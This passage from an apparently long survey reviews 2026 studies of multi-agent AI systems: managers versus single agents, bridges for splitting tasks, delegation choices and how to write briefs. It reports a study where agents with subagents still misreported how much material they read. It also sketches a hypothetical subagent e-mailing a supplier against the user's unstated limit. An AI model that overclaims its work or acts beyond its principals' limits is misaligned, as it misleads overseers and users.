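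Records of individual runs show why finance and Minecraft differ so much. To craft a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A managed group gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Delegating the first two jobs was pointless, because looking up a recipe is instant and every agent could already see the inventory. In the finance tasks, one worker could study regulatory news while others read company filings and assessed operations. A single agent had to do these in turn and explored each less thoroughly. This is roughly what Simon's idea of near decomposability would predict.

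Some differences, such as a 3% loss on software repair, are too small to interpret. For software repair and command-line jobs, each configuration attempted only 20 tasks, which leaves a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Averaging over eight models reduces this error, but not by enough. Kim and colleagues also kept prompts identical rather than tuning them to each structure, and newer models have since outperformed all the ones they used.

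### How managers affect errors

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and managed groups 4.4 times. These factors are estimates, based on records of the runs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. They can't be ratios of failure rates, because single agents failed about 53% of the time on the four benchmarks with the most tasks, and a group can't fail 17 times as often as that.

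A more ordinary measure is the group's failure rate divided by the single agent's. Kim and colleagues put this ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. On the four larger benchmarks, it is 0.630/0.534 = 1.18 for independent agents and 0.537/0.534 = 1.01 for managed groups. Adding a manager therefore removed most of the extra failures caused by splitting the work, but on average the group still did no better than one agent.

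The contrast between 17.2 and 4.4 also doesn't isolate the value of having somebody in charge, because the independent agents had no checking, not even a vote. Groups of equals who checked each other through debate had a factor of 7.8, so a good part of the improvement came from checking rather than rank.

Adding a manager reduced the rate at which agents left out information established earlier from a baseline of 16% to 25% down to 8.3%. Williamson's theory of control loss would suggest more omissions, since a manager adds handoffs. Perhaps a manager assembling several reports notices gaps that an agent absorbed in its own work misses. But letting workers in a managed group message each other raised coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, from 1.8% to 12.4%.

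### Whether a formula can pick the structure

Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts a configuration's score from the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. On configurations not used to fit it, the formula explained about 37% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.373). A simpler version using only the model's general ability and the number of tools and agents explained 36%.

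Yet the full formula picked the best of the five structures in 87% of held-back cases, against 20% for random choice. The two results are compatible because choosing a structure only requires getting the order right. If the formula predicts 30% for a single agent and 40% for a managed group, and the true scores are 60% and 70%, both predictions are 30 points too low but the choice is correct. The held-back cases came from the same six benchmarks, so the 87% applies to familiar kinds of task. The formula had trouble predicting scores on a benchmark it had not seen.

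The best-known rule from the study is that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. In the formula, the benefit of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The benefit reaches zero at P = 0.17, which corresponds to about 45%. But the 0.040 is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the other number were exact, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it.

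Kim and colleagues call this saturation effect their most robust finding. The single agent's score by itself held up under both of their stricter statistical checks, but this mostly shows that tasks that are easy for one agent are easy for groups too. The evidence that extra agents help less on easy tasks was weaker under both checks. Still, the 45% rule fit 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark for software repair and command-line jobs.

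The table suggests a more cautious version, that a high single-agent score is a reason to doubt that a manager will help, but a low score doesn't guarantee that one will. Managed groups did worse than a single agent on all three benchmarks where the single agent scored above 45%. Of the three where it scored lower, only finance showed a real gain.

### Finding the places where a task splits

*When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes a more direct approach by looking at how the steps of a task depend on one another. It represents the task as a graph in which each step is a point. An arrow runs from an earlier step to a later one if forgetting the earlier step would make the later action markedly worse. An arrow is a *bridge* if removing it would break the graph in two.

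In the purchasing example, the steps for reading Cedar's contract might connect to the rest of the job only through a finished list of clauses. That connection would be a bridge, so a subagent could safely do the reading. If the comparison kept raising new questions about the contract's wording, many arrows would connect the two parts and there would be no bridge.

Splitting a task at a bridge saves context because an agent rereads its whole history at every step. If each step adds *c* tokens, a task of *T* steps requires rereading c × T(T − 1)/2 tokens, or 780,000 tokens for 40 steps of 1,000 tokens each. Two agents with 20 steps each reread 190,000 apiece. Passing a 1,000-token result to the second agent, which rereads it at each step, adds at most 20,000, so the total is at most 400,000. Yuan and colleagues prove that a split at a bridge never increases the total number of tokens reread,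 provided that the whole sequence of steps is known in advance and that agents don't compress their histories.

In practice, nobody knows the graph until the work is finished, so the system has to guess. Yuan and colleagues built one called SAIGE, which starts a subagent only where it predicts a bridge and lets agents fetch one another's results when they need them. They compared it with a single agent and three earlier multi-agent methods, all in the same harness, with at most four agents and one level of delegation. These are the scores with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model released in August 2026:

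| Benchmark | Single agent | Three earlier methods | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line jobs (Terminal Bench 2.1) | 76.7 | 67.5 to 71.5 | 75.5 |
| Writing a software project (NL2Repo) | 48.7 | 41.0 to 47.4 | 49.2 |
| Research reports (Deep Research Bench II) | 51.5 | 48.4 to 54.4 | 55.2 |
| Everyday tasks (AgentIF-OneDay) | 53.6 | 52.7 to 65.9 | 71.8 |

Results with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna were similar. Splitting helped with research and everyday tasks but mostly hurt or made no difference on the two coding benchmarks, where the steps were more tightly connected. The parent agent in SAIGE waits while its subagent works, so SAIGE's advantage probably comes from keeping each agent's context clean rather than from parallel work.

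The everyday tasks had 2.82 bridges on average, and cutting them all would split a task into about four pieces. Four agents also scored highest, at 71.8, compared with 62.5 for two and 64.0 for six. Letting subagents start their own subagents lowered the four-agent score to 66.4 with two levels of delegation and 63.2 with three. This is some of the most direct evidence against tall hierarchies, though it covers only groups of up to six agents on two benchmarks.

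SAIGE's predictions scored only 0.66 on everyday tasks with DeepSeek's model, on a scale where 1 means finding every real bridge and no false ones. False bridges seemed to do more damage than missed ones, since a subagent could end up waiting for information that never arrived, and this is a reason to leave a task whole when in doubt. Yuan and colleagues explained why coding splits badly by examining finished runs, so that explanation has not been tested as a prediction.

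Speed is a separate benefit, and here too the task sets the limit. According to Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language model teams as distributed systems*, teams of language models scale according to the classical laws of distributed computing. The best known of these is Amdahl's law. If a fraction *s* of a job must happen in strict order, *N* workers can finish it at most

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

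times as fast as one. If half the job is sequential, ten workers are at most 1.8 times as fast, and no manager can improve on that by assigning the work better.

Even with a fixed number of agents, the best grouping depends on the task. In a test called ProgramLab, Lattimer and colleagues arranged the same ten agents either as one group or as separate teams. Each arrangement did better on some tasks, and choosing the right one gained up to 13 points. This agrees with contingency theory, the view in management research that no structure is best in all circumstances.

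### Whether agents can see finished work

Dochkina's experiment, by contrast, appears to be evidence against managers in general. Sixteen agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.875 when they took turns and chose their own roles, and 0.767 under a coordinator. The tasks called for plans with several dependent phases, such as moving an organisation to a stricter security system. The gap was similar with DeepSeek v3.2 (0.829 against 0.738) and GLM-5 (0.800 against 0.713). Another AI model graded each answer from 1 to 4 on four qualities, and Dochkina divided the total by 16, so the lead with Claude was about 1.7 points out of 16.

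But the two arrangements differed in more than whether they had a manager. Agents taking turns saw their predecessors' finished work, while the coordinator's workers carried out their parts of a single plan at the same time, without seeing each other's results. The coordinator and each worker got only one call to the model, so the coordinator couldn't review or combine the results after writing the plan. The experiment therefore can't show how much a manager's corrections help, which Agachan and colleagues investigate in a paired experiment.

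Dochkina's smaller pilot, with eight agents running on GPT-4.1 mini, helps to separate these factors:

| Arrangement | Has a manager | Agents choose roles | Agents see finished work | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take turns | No | Yes | Yes | 0.724 |
| A coordinator assigns roles | Yes | No | No | 0.640 |
| Agents announce intentions, then act together | No | Yes | No | 0.510 |
| Agents act together, knowing only past roles | No | Yes | No | 0.503 |

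Agents that chose their own roles without seeing the current work did worse than those under a coordinator, partly because they duplicated one another's roles. Taking turns most likely did best because agents could see finished work, and Dochkina offers much the same explanation. A fairer test would use a manager that hands out tasks one at a time and gives each worker the earlier results.

Dochkina also didn't compare either arrangement with a single agent. The sixteenth agent in line has fifteen earlier contributions to build on, so the process may be much like one agent revising its own draft many times. Taking turns is also slow, since sixteen agents must work one after another. The results depend on invented tasks and an AI judge, which might favour longer answers.

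Seeing other agents' work can also do harm by drawing all the agents towards the same idea. Lattimer and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to test three ways of organising agents on 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics. Independent agents solved 8 problems (35%) and a team of four solved 13 (57%). A phased organisation, which explores alternative approaches and has a team check each promising answer, solved 18 (78%).

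With so few problems, the uncertainty is large. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 37% to 74% for the team of four and from 58% to 90% for the phased organisation. The difference between 35% and 78% is much harder to attribute to chance. Solve rates alone can't show how much of the improvement came from better organisation and how much from any extra computing it used. Still, the results fit a plausible account in which agents do best by working in stages, first exploring separately and then examining one another's answers, which doesn't require giving any agent a permanent rank.

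### A company-style hierarchy on reading questions

Ranks look more useful in *OrgAgent*, which arranges agents in layers like a company's. Agents acting as chief executive, technology officer and operations officer plan the work. A drafter then writes an answer, with help from a reviewer and a specialist when the plan calls for them. One more agent produces the final version, and another checks its format. In the flat alternative, all of these agents except the format checker discuss the question as equals for up to three rounds.

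The experiment used three models and three sets of reading and reasoning questions. The hierarchy beat a single agent in all nine combinations of model and question set, and beat the flat team in seven. Its largest gains came on SQuAD 2.0, where a question may have no answer in the passage provided. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 63.1 on that set in the hierarchy, 31.1 in the flat team and 26.6 alone. The flat team's two wins were on MuSR, a set of puzzles told as long stories, such as murder mysteries. GPT-OSS-120B scored 69.0 on those puzzles in the flat team and 59.5 in the hierarchy.

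The scoring rule for SQuAD may explain part of the hierarchy's lead. It compares the words of an answer with those of a reference answer:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is three words long and the answer is a twenty-word sentence containing them, P is 0.15, R is 1 and F1 is 0.26. Single agents scored between 25 and 31 out of 100 on this benchmark, about what they would score if they often answered correctly but in too many words. If so, a hierarchy whose last stage puts answers into the required form would score much higher without understanding the passage any better.

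The hierarchy was also better at declining to answer questions that had no answer. In its standard setting it abstained on 19% to 37% of them, while flat teams abstained on at most 3% and single agents never did. If half the questions were unanswerable, this difference alone would account for about 18 of the 32 points by which GPT-OSS-120B did better in the hierarchy than in the flat team. Admitting that a document doesn't settle a question is a real improvement that would matter to the purchasing officer. But the hierarchy still answered most of the unanswerable questions, and telling a single agent that it may reply "not stated" would be a much simpler remedy to try first.

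### What the extra computing buys

On SQuAD 2.0 with GPT-OSS-120B, the hierarchy in *OrgAgent* used 3,318 tokens per question, compared with 13,021 for the flat team and 425 for the single agent. Across all models and benchmarks, it used 46% to 79% fewer tokens than the flat team, where more agents discuss every question at length. But the single agent was never tested with eight times as many tokens for drafting and checking its own answer, so the comparison can't show whether the hierarchy did better because of its ranks or because it used more tokens.

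Kim and colleagues controlled for this more carefully, and the advantage of groups mostly disappeared outside finance. On the four larger benchmarks, single agents succeeded 46.6% of the time and managed groups 46.3%. By their count, a single agent achieved 3.1 times as many successes per thousand tokens as a managed group and 5 times as many as a hybrid group. This seems inconsistent with their statement that every structure had the same budget of reasoning tokens, unless only one of the two figures includes messages between agents. Single agents also took fewer turns, averaging 7, compared with 28 for managed groups and 44 for hybrids.

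Dividing work among agents can cost less if the division follows the structure of the task. On research reports with DeepSeek's model, SAIGE read slightly fewer tokens than a single agent, 2.75 billion against 2.81 billion, but its agents wrote almost three times as many, 20 million against 7 million. Providers usually charge more for tokens a model writes than for those it reads.

*Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Zou, 2026) most clearly separates the benefit of teamwork from that of extra computing. The teams had no fixed manager and learned from a few dozen practice problems how to organise roles, phases of discussion and the flow of information. On five mathematics and physics benchmarks, they averaged 66.7%, while their strongest member scored 48.8% alone and 58.7% when given as much computing as the whole team. Extra computing therefore accounted for about 10 points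 of the team's 18-point lead, and teamwork for the other 8.

Those 8 points are still a meaningful gain. The teams also beat the 59.0% a perfect judge would get by always picking the best of the members' separate answers, so they must have solved problems that no member had solved alone. Zou found that teams helped most on benchmarks where they could tell correct reasoning from incorrect once it appeared, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across only eight benchmarks. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in finance, where groups whose members checked each other's work cut errors by 31%, compared with 23% on average, because structured numbers are easier to verify.

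### Why the studies favour different structures

Dochkina and *OrgAgent* conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Dochkina's coordinator gave workers a plan, but they couldn't see one another's results. In *OrgAgent*'s company-style hierarchy, a reviewer reads the draft and a later agent turns the reviewed work into a final answer. The winning arrangement in both experiments let agents build on finished work. Only *OrgAgent*'s had a boss, which suggests that the flow of information mattered more than the chain of command.

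Flat teams also differ widely from one another. In Kim and colleagues' study, agents in flat teams followed a set debate procedure and did about as well as managed groups. Agents left to work out their own relationships have more trouble. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when each can treat the others as tools that take a defined request and return a defined result, but struggle when they must deal with one another as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. A manager can provide defined requests and results, but so can a fixed order of turns or an agreed debate format.

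The nature of the task still matters with stronger models. Kim and colleagues tested agents on Terminal-Bench, and Yuan and colleagues used a later version of it. Single agents scored about 34% in the first study and 77% in the second, and they outperformed the managed groups in the first and all four multi-agent methods in the second. However, Yuan and colleagues' results on everyday tasks don't fit the 45% rule. A single agent already scored 54 with DeepSeek's model and 62 with GPT-5.6 Luna, and SAIGE added 18 and 12 points. The benchmarks score different things, so the rule may still hold where Kim and colleagues found it, but these results count against treating 45% as a general limit.

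Weaker models may need more structure, though the evidence is thin. When Dochkina let eight agents organise themselves freely, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better than with fixed roles (0.594 against 0.574), while the weaker GLM-5 did worse (0.519 against 0.574). But GLM-5 did better when the agents took turns than when they worked under a coordinator. It seems to have needed some input to build on, and other agents' finished work served at least as well as a coordinator's instructions.

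Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in managed groups doing web research. In all three model families, strong workers under a weak manager did better than weak workers under a strong one, although the company analogy would put the best model at the top. With Anthropic's models, a weak manager with strong workers scored 0.42, while a group of only strong models scored 0.32. OpenAI's and Google's models did worse when mixed than when all were strong, so a weak manager is not an advantage in general. But someone who can afford only a few calls to an expensive model may do better to use them for the work itself than for managing it.

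## Experiments on what a manager agent adds

In Kim and colleagues' web-research results, giving the stronger model to the workers was better than giving it to the manager. An experiment on software repair suggests the opposite, because a strong manager brought a cheap worker up to about the level of a strong agent working alone. A manager chooses what to hand over, writes the plan, reviews the work and may order a revision. Some experiments switch these jobs on and off individually, which comparisons of whole structures can't do.

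### A strong manager over a cheap worker

Rui Liu (2026), in *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?*, describes ManagerWorker, a pair of agents that repairs faults in published software. The manager runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the worker on GPT-5-mini, a small, cheap model from OpenAI. Only the worker can open files, edit code and run commands. The manager works entirely from text, namely the fault report and whatever the worker writes back. A repair goes through four steps:

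1. The manager reads the fault report and sets two or three narrow questions about the code, such as where a certain function is and how it treats missing values.
2. Workers investigate in parallel and send short written reports. The manager then asks more questions or writes a plan, and in the third round it has to write the plan.
3. A worker makes the change. Its first prompt contains the plan but leaves the details to the worker's judgement.
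4. The manager approves the change or sends corrections, and the prompt for a retry tells the worker to follow them exactly. The process stops after three attempts.

An ordinary program moves the job from step to step and counts the rounds, so neither model has to remember where it is.

Liu chose to give workers loose instructions first and strict ones afterwards, after testing the alternatives on 50 faults. This approach repaired 32 faults, compared with 27 for loose instructions throughout and 26 for strict ones throughout. Workers given only strict instructions produced no usable change in eight cases, because a manager that has never seen the code sometimes writes a plan that doesn't fit it. Workers given only loose instructions tended to drift from the plan and try to improve unrelated code. A lead of five or six faults in 50 is only suggestive, but the reasoning is sensible, since the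 first attempt shows the manager what the code is like.

The main comparison used 200 faults from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark drawn from real Python projects. The token counts are Liu's estimates.

| Arrangement | Faults repaired | Strong-model tokens per fault | Cheap-model tokens per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong manager, cheap worker | 62% | 6,600 | 60,000 |
| Strong model alone | 60% | 30,000 | 0 |
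| Cheap worker, strong reviewer | 53% | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Cheap model alone | 51% | 0 | 15,000 |

The top two rows differ by only four faults, which is effectively a tie, so the case for the pair depends on cost. The pair uses more than twice as many tokens in total but less than a quarter as many from the strong model. It therefore saves money if a token from the cheap model costs less than about 39% as much as one from the strong model ((30,000 − 6,600)/60,000).

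The manager very probably helped the cheap worker. The difference between 62% and 51% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 21 points. But the managed worker used four times as many tokens as the cheap model alone. Liu didn't test a cheap model that could make several attempts and check them itself, so some of the gain may come from the extra work rather than the manager's direction.

### How capable the manager has to be

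Liu also put GPT-5-mini in charge of another copy of GPT-5-mini. The pair repaired 21 of 50 faults (42%), while the model alone repaired 22 of the same 50 (44%). Liu concludes that a hierarchy without a real gap in ability between manager and worker does harm.

A difference of one fault can't support that. Liu reports that two runs of an identical setup solved five and four faults out of ten, so a rerun alone might produce such a difference. The 95% interval for the effect of the weak manager runs from about −21 to +17 points, which is consistent with either serious harm or a substantial benefit. The test does show waste, since the weak pair used about five times as many tokens as the single agent for no visible gain. It also gives fair evidence that the manager's ability matters, because with the same worker and the same steps, the strong manager repaired 32 of these faults and the weak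 one 21.

Results from another system count against the idea that a gap in ability between manager and workers is necessary. In *AOrchestra* (2026), a manager creates subagents to suit each task. Google's Gemini-3-Flash scored 49% when it worked alone and 80% when it managed copies of itself. When the much smaller Qwen3-8B managed the same Gemini workers, the score was 57%, so even a manager far weaker than its workers improved on Gemini alone, though by much less. The average cost per task rose from $0.07 for Gemini alone to $0.36 under the weak manager and $0.79 under the strong one.

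Most of these experiments suggest that a limited budget is better spent on the manager than on the workers. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) varied the manager and worker models separately on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. With a manager of 8 billion parameters (weights) that reasoned before acting, the system scored 23.0 with workers of 1.7 billion parameters and 23.6 with workers of 32 billion. When the manager didn't reason first, scores fell to between about 8 and 13, and the size of the workers mattered more. *OptAgent* (2026) reports a similar pattern in software that runs buildings. Small specialists under a strong manager came close to the best results, while using stronger specialists under a weak manager improved results little.

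The workers' tasks probably explain Kim and colleagues' contrary result. A worker that reads a sensor or calls one tool needs little judgement, while one doing web research must decide which pages to believe. Good direction has limits when the work itself is hard. *Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) gave weak models plans written by strong ones for writing code that runs on graphics chips, a demanding kind of programming. The plans helped, but the weak models generally still did worse than the strong ones.

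A manager may still need a minimum level of ability to make use of the structure around it. *The Harness Effect* (2026) compared six models on eight kinds of task before and after a change of harness. Of the 48 combinations of model and task, 30 improved and seven got worse, with all seven declines coming from three of the models. Most of the declines were on tasks that relied heavily on coordination. However, the whole harness changed, so the comparison can't show that those models performed poorly at managing in particular.

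Liu's explanation is that developers train models to work alone. In training, one agent reads the files, thinks, edits and checks in one continuous context, but a manager has to do only half of that job. When Liu's manager could open files, it tended to read one, decide that somebody had already fixed the fault, and stop. It solved at most one of five trial faults with file access, two without it, and three when it could also ask follow-up questions. In one early run it asked 317 questions about a single fault. When GPT-5-mini was the worker and received a vague instruction, it often described what it intended to do but didn't do it.

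The explanation fits these episodes, but there were only five trial faults, and Liu had no comparison model trained to delegate. *AOrchestra* offers some support, because training the small Qwen manager on examples of orchestration raised its score from 57% to 68%. But training on examples improves models at most tasks, so this gain doesn't show that solitary training caused the original weakness.

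### Directing the work or reviewing it

Liu argues that a manager's value lies mainly in directing, because a strong reviewer added only 2 points to the cheap worker's score and full direction added another 9. That 9-point gain, from 53% to 62%, is uncertain. Its confidence interval runs from about −1 to 18 points, and the directed worker used twice as many tokens. Liu also changed the review-only process partway through, for example by showing the reviewer more of the code. This seems not to have affected the conclusion, since direction led by about 8 points on the first hundred faults and by 9 or 10 on the second.

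*Review Beats Planning* (Miller, 2026) found that a larger general model improved a small coding model's results by reviewing its programs, but not by planning them. The small model alone solved 78.0% of 164 short programming problems. Its score fell to 75.6% when the larger model first wrote an analysis of how to solve each problem, and rose to 87.8% when the larger model instead looked for bugs in the finished program. The larger model scored 84.1% by itself, so letting it write the code would have provided about 6 of the 10 points gained from review.

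Planning led to four fewer solved problems, which is too few to prove harm, but it clearly didn't help. Of 15 programs that planning spoiled, seven failed because the coder used a library function the plan suggested but didn't load the library. Two more failed because the planner tried to account for special cases that didn't exist.

The two experiments differ in how much the agents had to find out. Miller's prompts contained everything relevant to the problems, so the planner had no information that the coder lacked. A fault in a large software project could be in any of hundreds of files, and Liu's manager wrote its plan only after workers had reported what was in them. Directions are more useful when they are based on information the worker doesn't already have.

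Good advice at the start can help. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) put correct engineering advice before the problem statement on 41 software tasks, and the worker succeeded more often than with no advice (p ≤ 0.004). Miller's planner therefore probably failed because of the content of its advice, not its timing.

*HTN-Orchestrate* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested when a manager should plan the details of a task. The system has a planner at the top and a local manager for each part of the task, and it plans later parts in detail only once earlier results are in. It scored 92.0% on 200 difficult web-research questions, compared with 90.5% when it planned everything at the outset. It scored 89.5% when a single agent replaced each local manager and its workers, and the same when the planner was not allowed to rebuild a failed plan.

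These differences are only three to five questions, so the ranking of the three functions means nothing. The records of effort are more informative. The median question took 30 minutes and 16 calls to workers when the planner planned everything at the outset, and 25 minutes and 14 calls when it waited for early results. In one case, the planner that waited learned which four people had written a game supplement, and could then ask which of them had written a certain children's book. The version that planned in advance had to search for children's authors in general and match the lists afterwards.

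Managers also combine workers' results, and a stronger model seems to help there too. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) had a weak model make several independent attempts at each task and compared two models at merging them. The stronger one generally did better. On one web-research benchmark, it scored higher than always picking the best of eight attempts would have, so it must have produced some right answers by combining attempts that were all wrong.

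### The power to order a revision

Agachan and colleagues examined whether a manager should be able to make a worker redo its work. Their teams wrote business reports on 43 gaming laptops, using product listings and customer reviews. Each team had a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager. A hierarchical team and a flat team each wrote one report on every laptop, with the same models in the same roles. The hierarchical team's manager could reject work and require up to two revisions. The flat team's manager could only comment, and the run ended once the critic had read the draft.

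Five language models scored the reports from 1 to 5. The flat teams' reports scored higher for usefulness (d = 0.42) and clarity (d = 0.34), where *d* is the average difference within a pair divided by the standard deviation of those differences. Both differences were about 0.09 points, which is small but fairly consistent, and the flat report had the better overall score for 28 of the 43 laptops. The usefulness result held whichever judge Agachan and colleagues left out, but the clarity result became doubtful without certain judges. The hierarchical teams used 51.5% more tokens.

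The difference arose after the manager asked for changes. The hierarchical writer's first draft was no different from the flat team's report in length, vocabulary or caution. When revised, the typical draft kept 88% of its text and gained qualifications. The final hierarchical reports contained 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could", than the flat reports, at about the same length. In the 11 runs where the manager never asked for changes, the hierarchical reports scored slightly higher than their flat counterparts, though with so few pairs the difference could easily be chance.

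Hedging is appropriate when the evidence is weak, such as when a laptop's reviews only hint at a battery fault, so counting words like "may" can't separate honest doubt from evasion. The judges marked the revised reports down, but two human readers who compared 20 pairs disagreed with each other. One preferred the flat report in 14 of 20 comparisons, and the other in 7 of 19.

Agachan and colleagues conclude that authority improves quality when the manager can verify the work and harms it when the manager can only give an opinion. Their experiment supports at most the second claim. The list of technical specifications was the only part of a report that anyone could check against a record, and it was fully correct in 85 of the 86 reports. A manager had almost nothing to correct, so the experiment couldn't show that a manager improves quality by checking the work and ordering corrections.

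Even the second half needs care, because the experiment compares a report that a manager sent back with one that nobody revised. The harm could come from revising without new information, whoever suggests it. A third team, in which the writer receives the same comments but may ignore them, would separate the effect of the manager's authority from the effect of revision. Planting errors in some of the specifications would test the claim about verification. The result may also depend on the workers being language models. Agachan and colleagues cite a preregistered experiment by Zohrehvand and colleagues in which an AI manager improved human workers' performance just by communicating with them.

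Miller provides better evidence that verification matters. Review raised the score by 9.8 points on problems with detailed descriptions and worked examples, but by only 2.3 on a second set of 378 problems, most of which had a one-line description. A reviewer that doesn't know exactly what a program should do misses bugs and reports false ones. Having the larger model first write a fuller description made no difference on the second set, presumably because it had to guess at the same missing details. The two sets also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

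*Trace2Eval* (2026) shows how large the gain can be when the reviewer has a precise standard. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's coding work scored 76.85 at first and 96.13 after a revision guided by a written list of criteria. But the same criteria produced both the feedback and the score, so the feedback told the model what it would be graded on. In the three-supplier example, this result favours a reviewer that looks up page 31 of Cedar's contract and reports that the price cap has a condition. A manager that only asks for a more careful comparison is likely to get the same comparison in more cautious wording.

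### Choosing what to delegate

All of these experiments had delegation built in. In ordinary use a manager must also decide whether a task is worth handing over, and current models are poor at this. For *MS-Eval*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 166 office-style tasks in areas such as course administration, online shops and railway bookings. They judged that 89 called for subagents, because parts could run in parallel or would fill the main agent's context with search results, and that a single agent could do the other 77 efficiently.

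The table gives the share of each group that eight models delegated. The last two columns compare the results on tasks that each model chose to delegate with the results of the same model working alone. These figures are calculated from the ratios that Ding and colleagues report, and the costs include only successful tasks.

| Model | Delegated when useful | Delegated when not | Change in success | Cost |
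|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | 94% | −26% | 2.6× |
| GLM-5.3 | 91% | 65% | +3% | 1.5× |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 84% | 60% | +19% | 1.6× |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83% | 57% | +2% | 2.0× |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 73% | 51% | +5% | 2.1× |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61% | 30% | −15% | 1.9× |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 17% | +29% | 1.0× |
| MiniMax-M3 | 20% | 9% | −25% | 1.7× |

GPT-5.6 Sol delegated almost everything and showed no sign of telling the two groups apart. Kimi K3 separated them best, by 32 points, and was the only model whose success improved without a higher cost. Good selection isn't sufficient, though, since Claude Sonnet 5 separated the groups nearly as well and still did worse with subagents than without.

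How readily a model delegates also depends on which helpers its prompt lists. When DeepSeek's model could choose only from general helpers, such as an "explorer" and a "coder", it delegated 47% of the tasks that called for it and 9% of the others. With a list of specialists, such as a financial analyst and a report builder, it delegated 83% and 57%. Ding and colleagues recommend the specialists because their overall index heavily penalises failing to delegate when a task calls for it. However, the general list produced a wider gap between the two delegation rates, 38 percentage points against 26, so the model distinguished better between the two kinds of task.

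Ding and colleagues also gave DeepSeek's model the correct delegation plan for every task. It then succeeded about as often as a single agent and took roughly 13% fewer steps, but cost about 3.2 times as much. The similar success rate is partly a result of how they labelled the tasks, since they asked where subagents would be efficient rather than where a single agent would fail.

Models also have difficulty choosing the right helper. *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let each of 11 models pass parts of a task to any of the others. When the models knew only the others' names, they picked the one with the best record at the relevant skill 14% of the time, compared with about 10% for a random choice. Letting them look up each candidate's record raised this to 29.5%, but it was only 21% when the prompt also included descriptions from those records. The models chose others from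 their own maker 1.5 to 3.7 times as often as expected by chance.

Better choices made no measurable difference to the final results, probably because the models seldom delegated. Given only names, they delegated between 0.02 and 0.41 times per task, depending on the benchmark. Gao and colleagues estimate that perfect delegation would add 15 to 31 points, but they call this an optimistic bound. It assumes that the best-suited model takes over the entire task and does as well as it did on earlier tasks.

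A manager can lower scores even on a task that divides perfectly. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) tested requests for several unrelated facts at once, such as the publication years of five books. Manager and workers ran on the same model, and only the workers could search the web. On facts from before the models' training ended, single agents and managers that had to delegate both averaged 77%. On newer facts, single agents scored 75% and those managers scored 66%. Managers allowed to answer from memory did so for 21% of all items and scored no better, at 64% on the newer facts.

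The manager caused some of the loss by changing the question or overruling a correct answer. Asked when the 2026 novel *The Night We Met* came out, GPT-5 told the worker to find the release year of a song with that title. The worker correctly reported the song's year, 2015, which was the wrong answer to the original question. In another run, the worker gave the right year for a novel and the manager overruled it from memory. The exception was Qwen3-30B, the weakest of the four models, which did better under forced delegation in six of eight conditions. This is further evidence against Liu's claim that a weak manager does harm when its worker is equally weak.

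Delegation can also help agents read more without making their final reports more honest. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) compared 600 runs in which agents had to use subagents with 600 in which they couldn't. The agents with subagents read more of the material, but when they left some unread, their reports were still misleading about how much they had read.

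## How much prompts can carry between agents

When GPT-5 asked a worker about a song instead of a novel, the worker carried out the order correctly. It never saw the original question, so it could not notice the mistake. How much of a manager's understanding reaches a worker depends on what the manager puts in the order and on which instructions the worker follows when they conflict.

### What an order has to contain

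A worker agent starts with general knowledge, the tools the harness gives it and the text of its order. It lacks what an employee picks up from colleagues and earlier projects, so the order has to include the objective, the reasons for it, the limits, the tools, the form of the answer, when to stop and when to ask someone. Osmani's list of what belongs in a brief covers nearly all of this but leaves out the reasons.

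Suppose again that the terms specialist in the three-supplier example can e-mail the company's lawyers, and that the manager sends it this brief:

> You are a world-class contract lawyer. Review the Alder, Birch and Cedar contracts thoroughly, rank them by legal risk, and clear up anything ambiguous.

The purchasing officer had asked for a comparison "without contacting the suppliers", but the manager's brief omits those words. The manager could have left them out innocently, since a ban on contacting suppliers doesn't seem relevant to a legal review. The specialist then finds that Cedar may terminate the contract "on reasonable notice", with no number of days given. It has been told to clear up ambiguities, it can send e-mail, and Cedar's address is on the contract's first page. It therefore writes to Cedar, though every agent below the manager has followed all the instructions it received.

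Now suppose the officer has also explained that the suppliers must not find out about the comparison. A better brief fits in fewer than 200 words:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Objective | Rank the three attached contracts by legal risk to us as the buyer. The purchasing officer will use the ranking to choose a supplier. |
| Original request | "Compare these contracts and recommend one, without contacting the suppliers." |
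| Limit and reason | Do not contact Alder, Birch or Cedar, directly or through anyone else. They must not learn that we are comparing them. Copy this limit and the original request into every order you write. |
| Tools | Read the three files. Use e-mail only to reach our own lawyers. Start up to three interns. |
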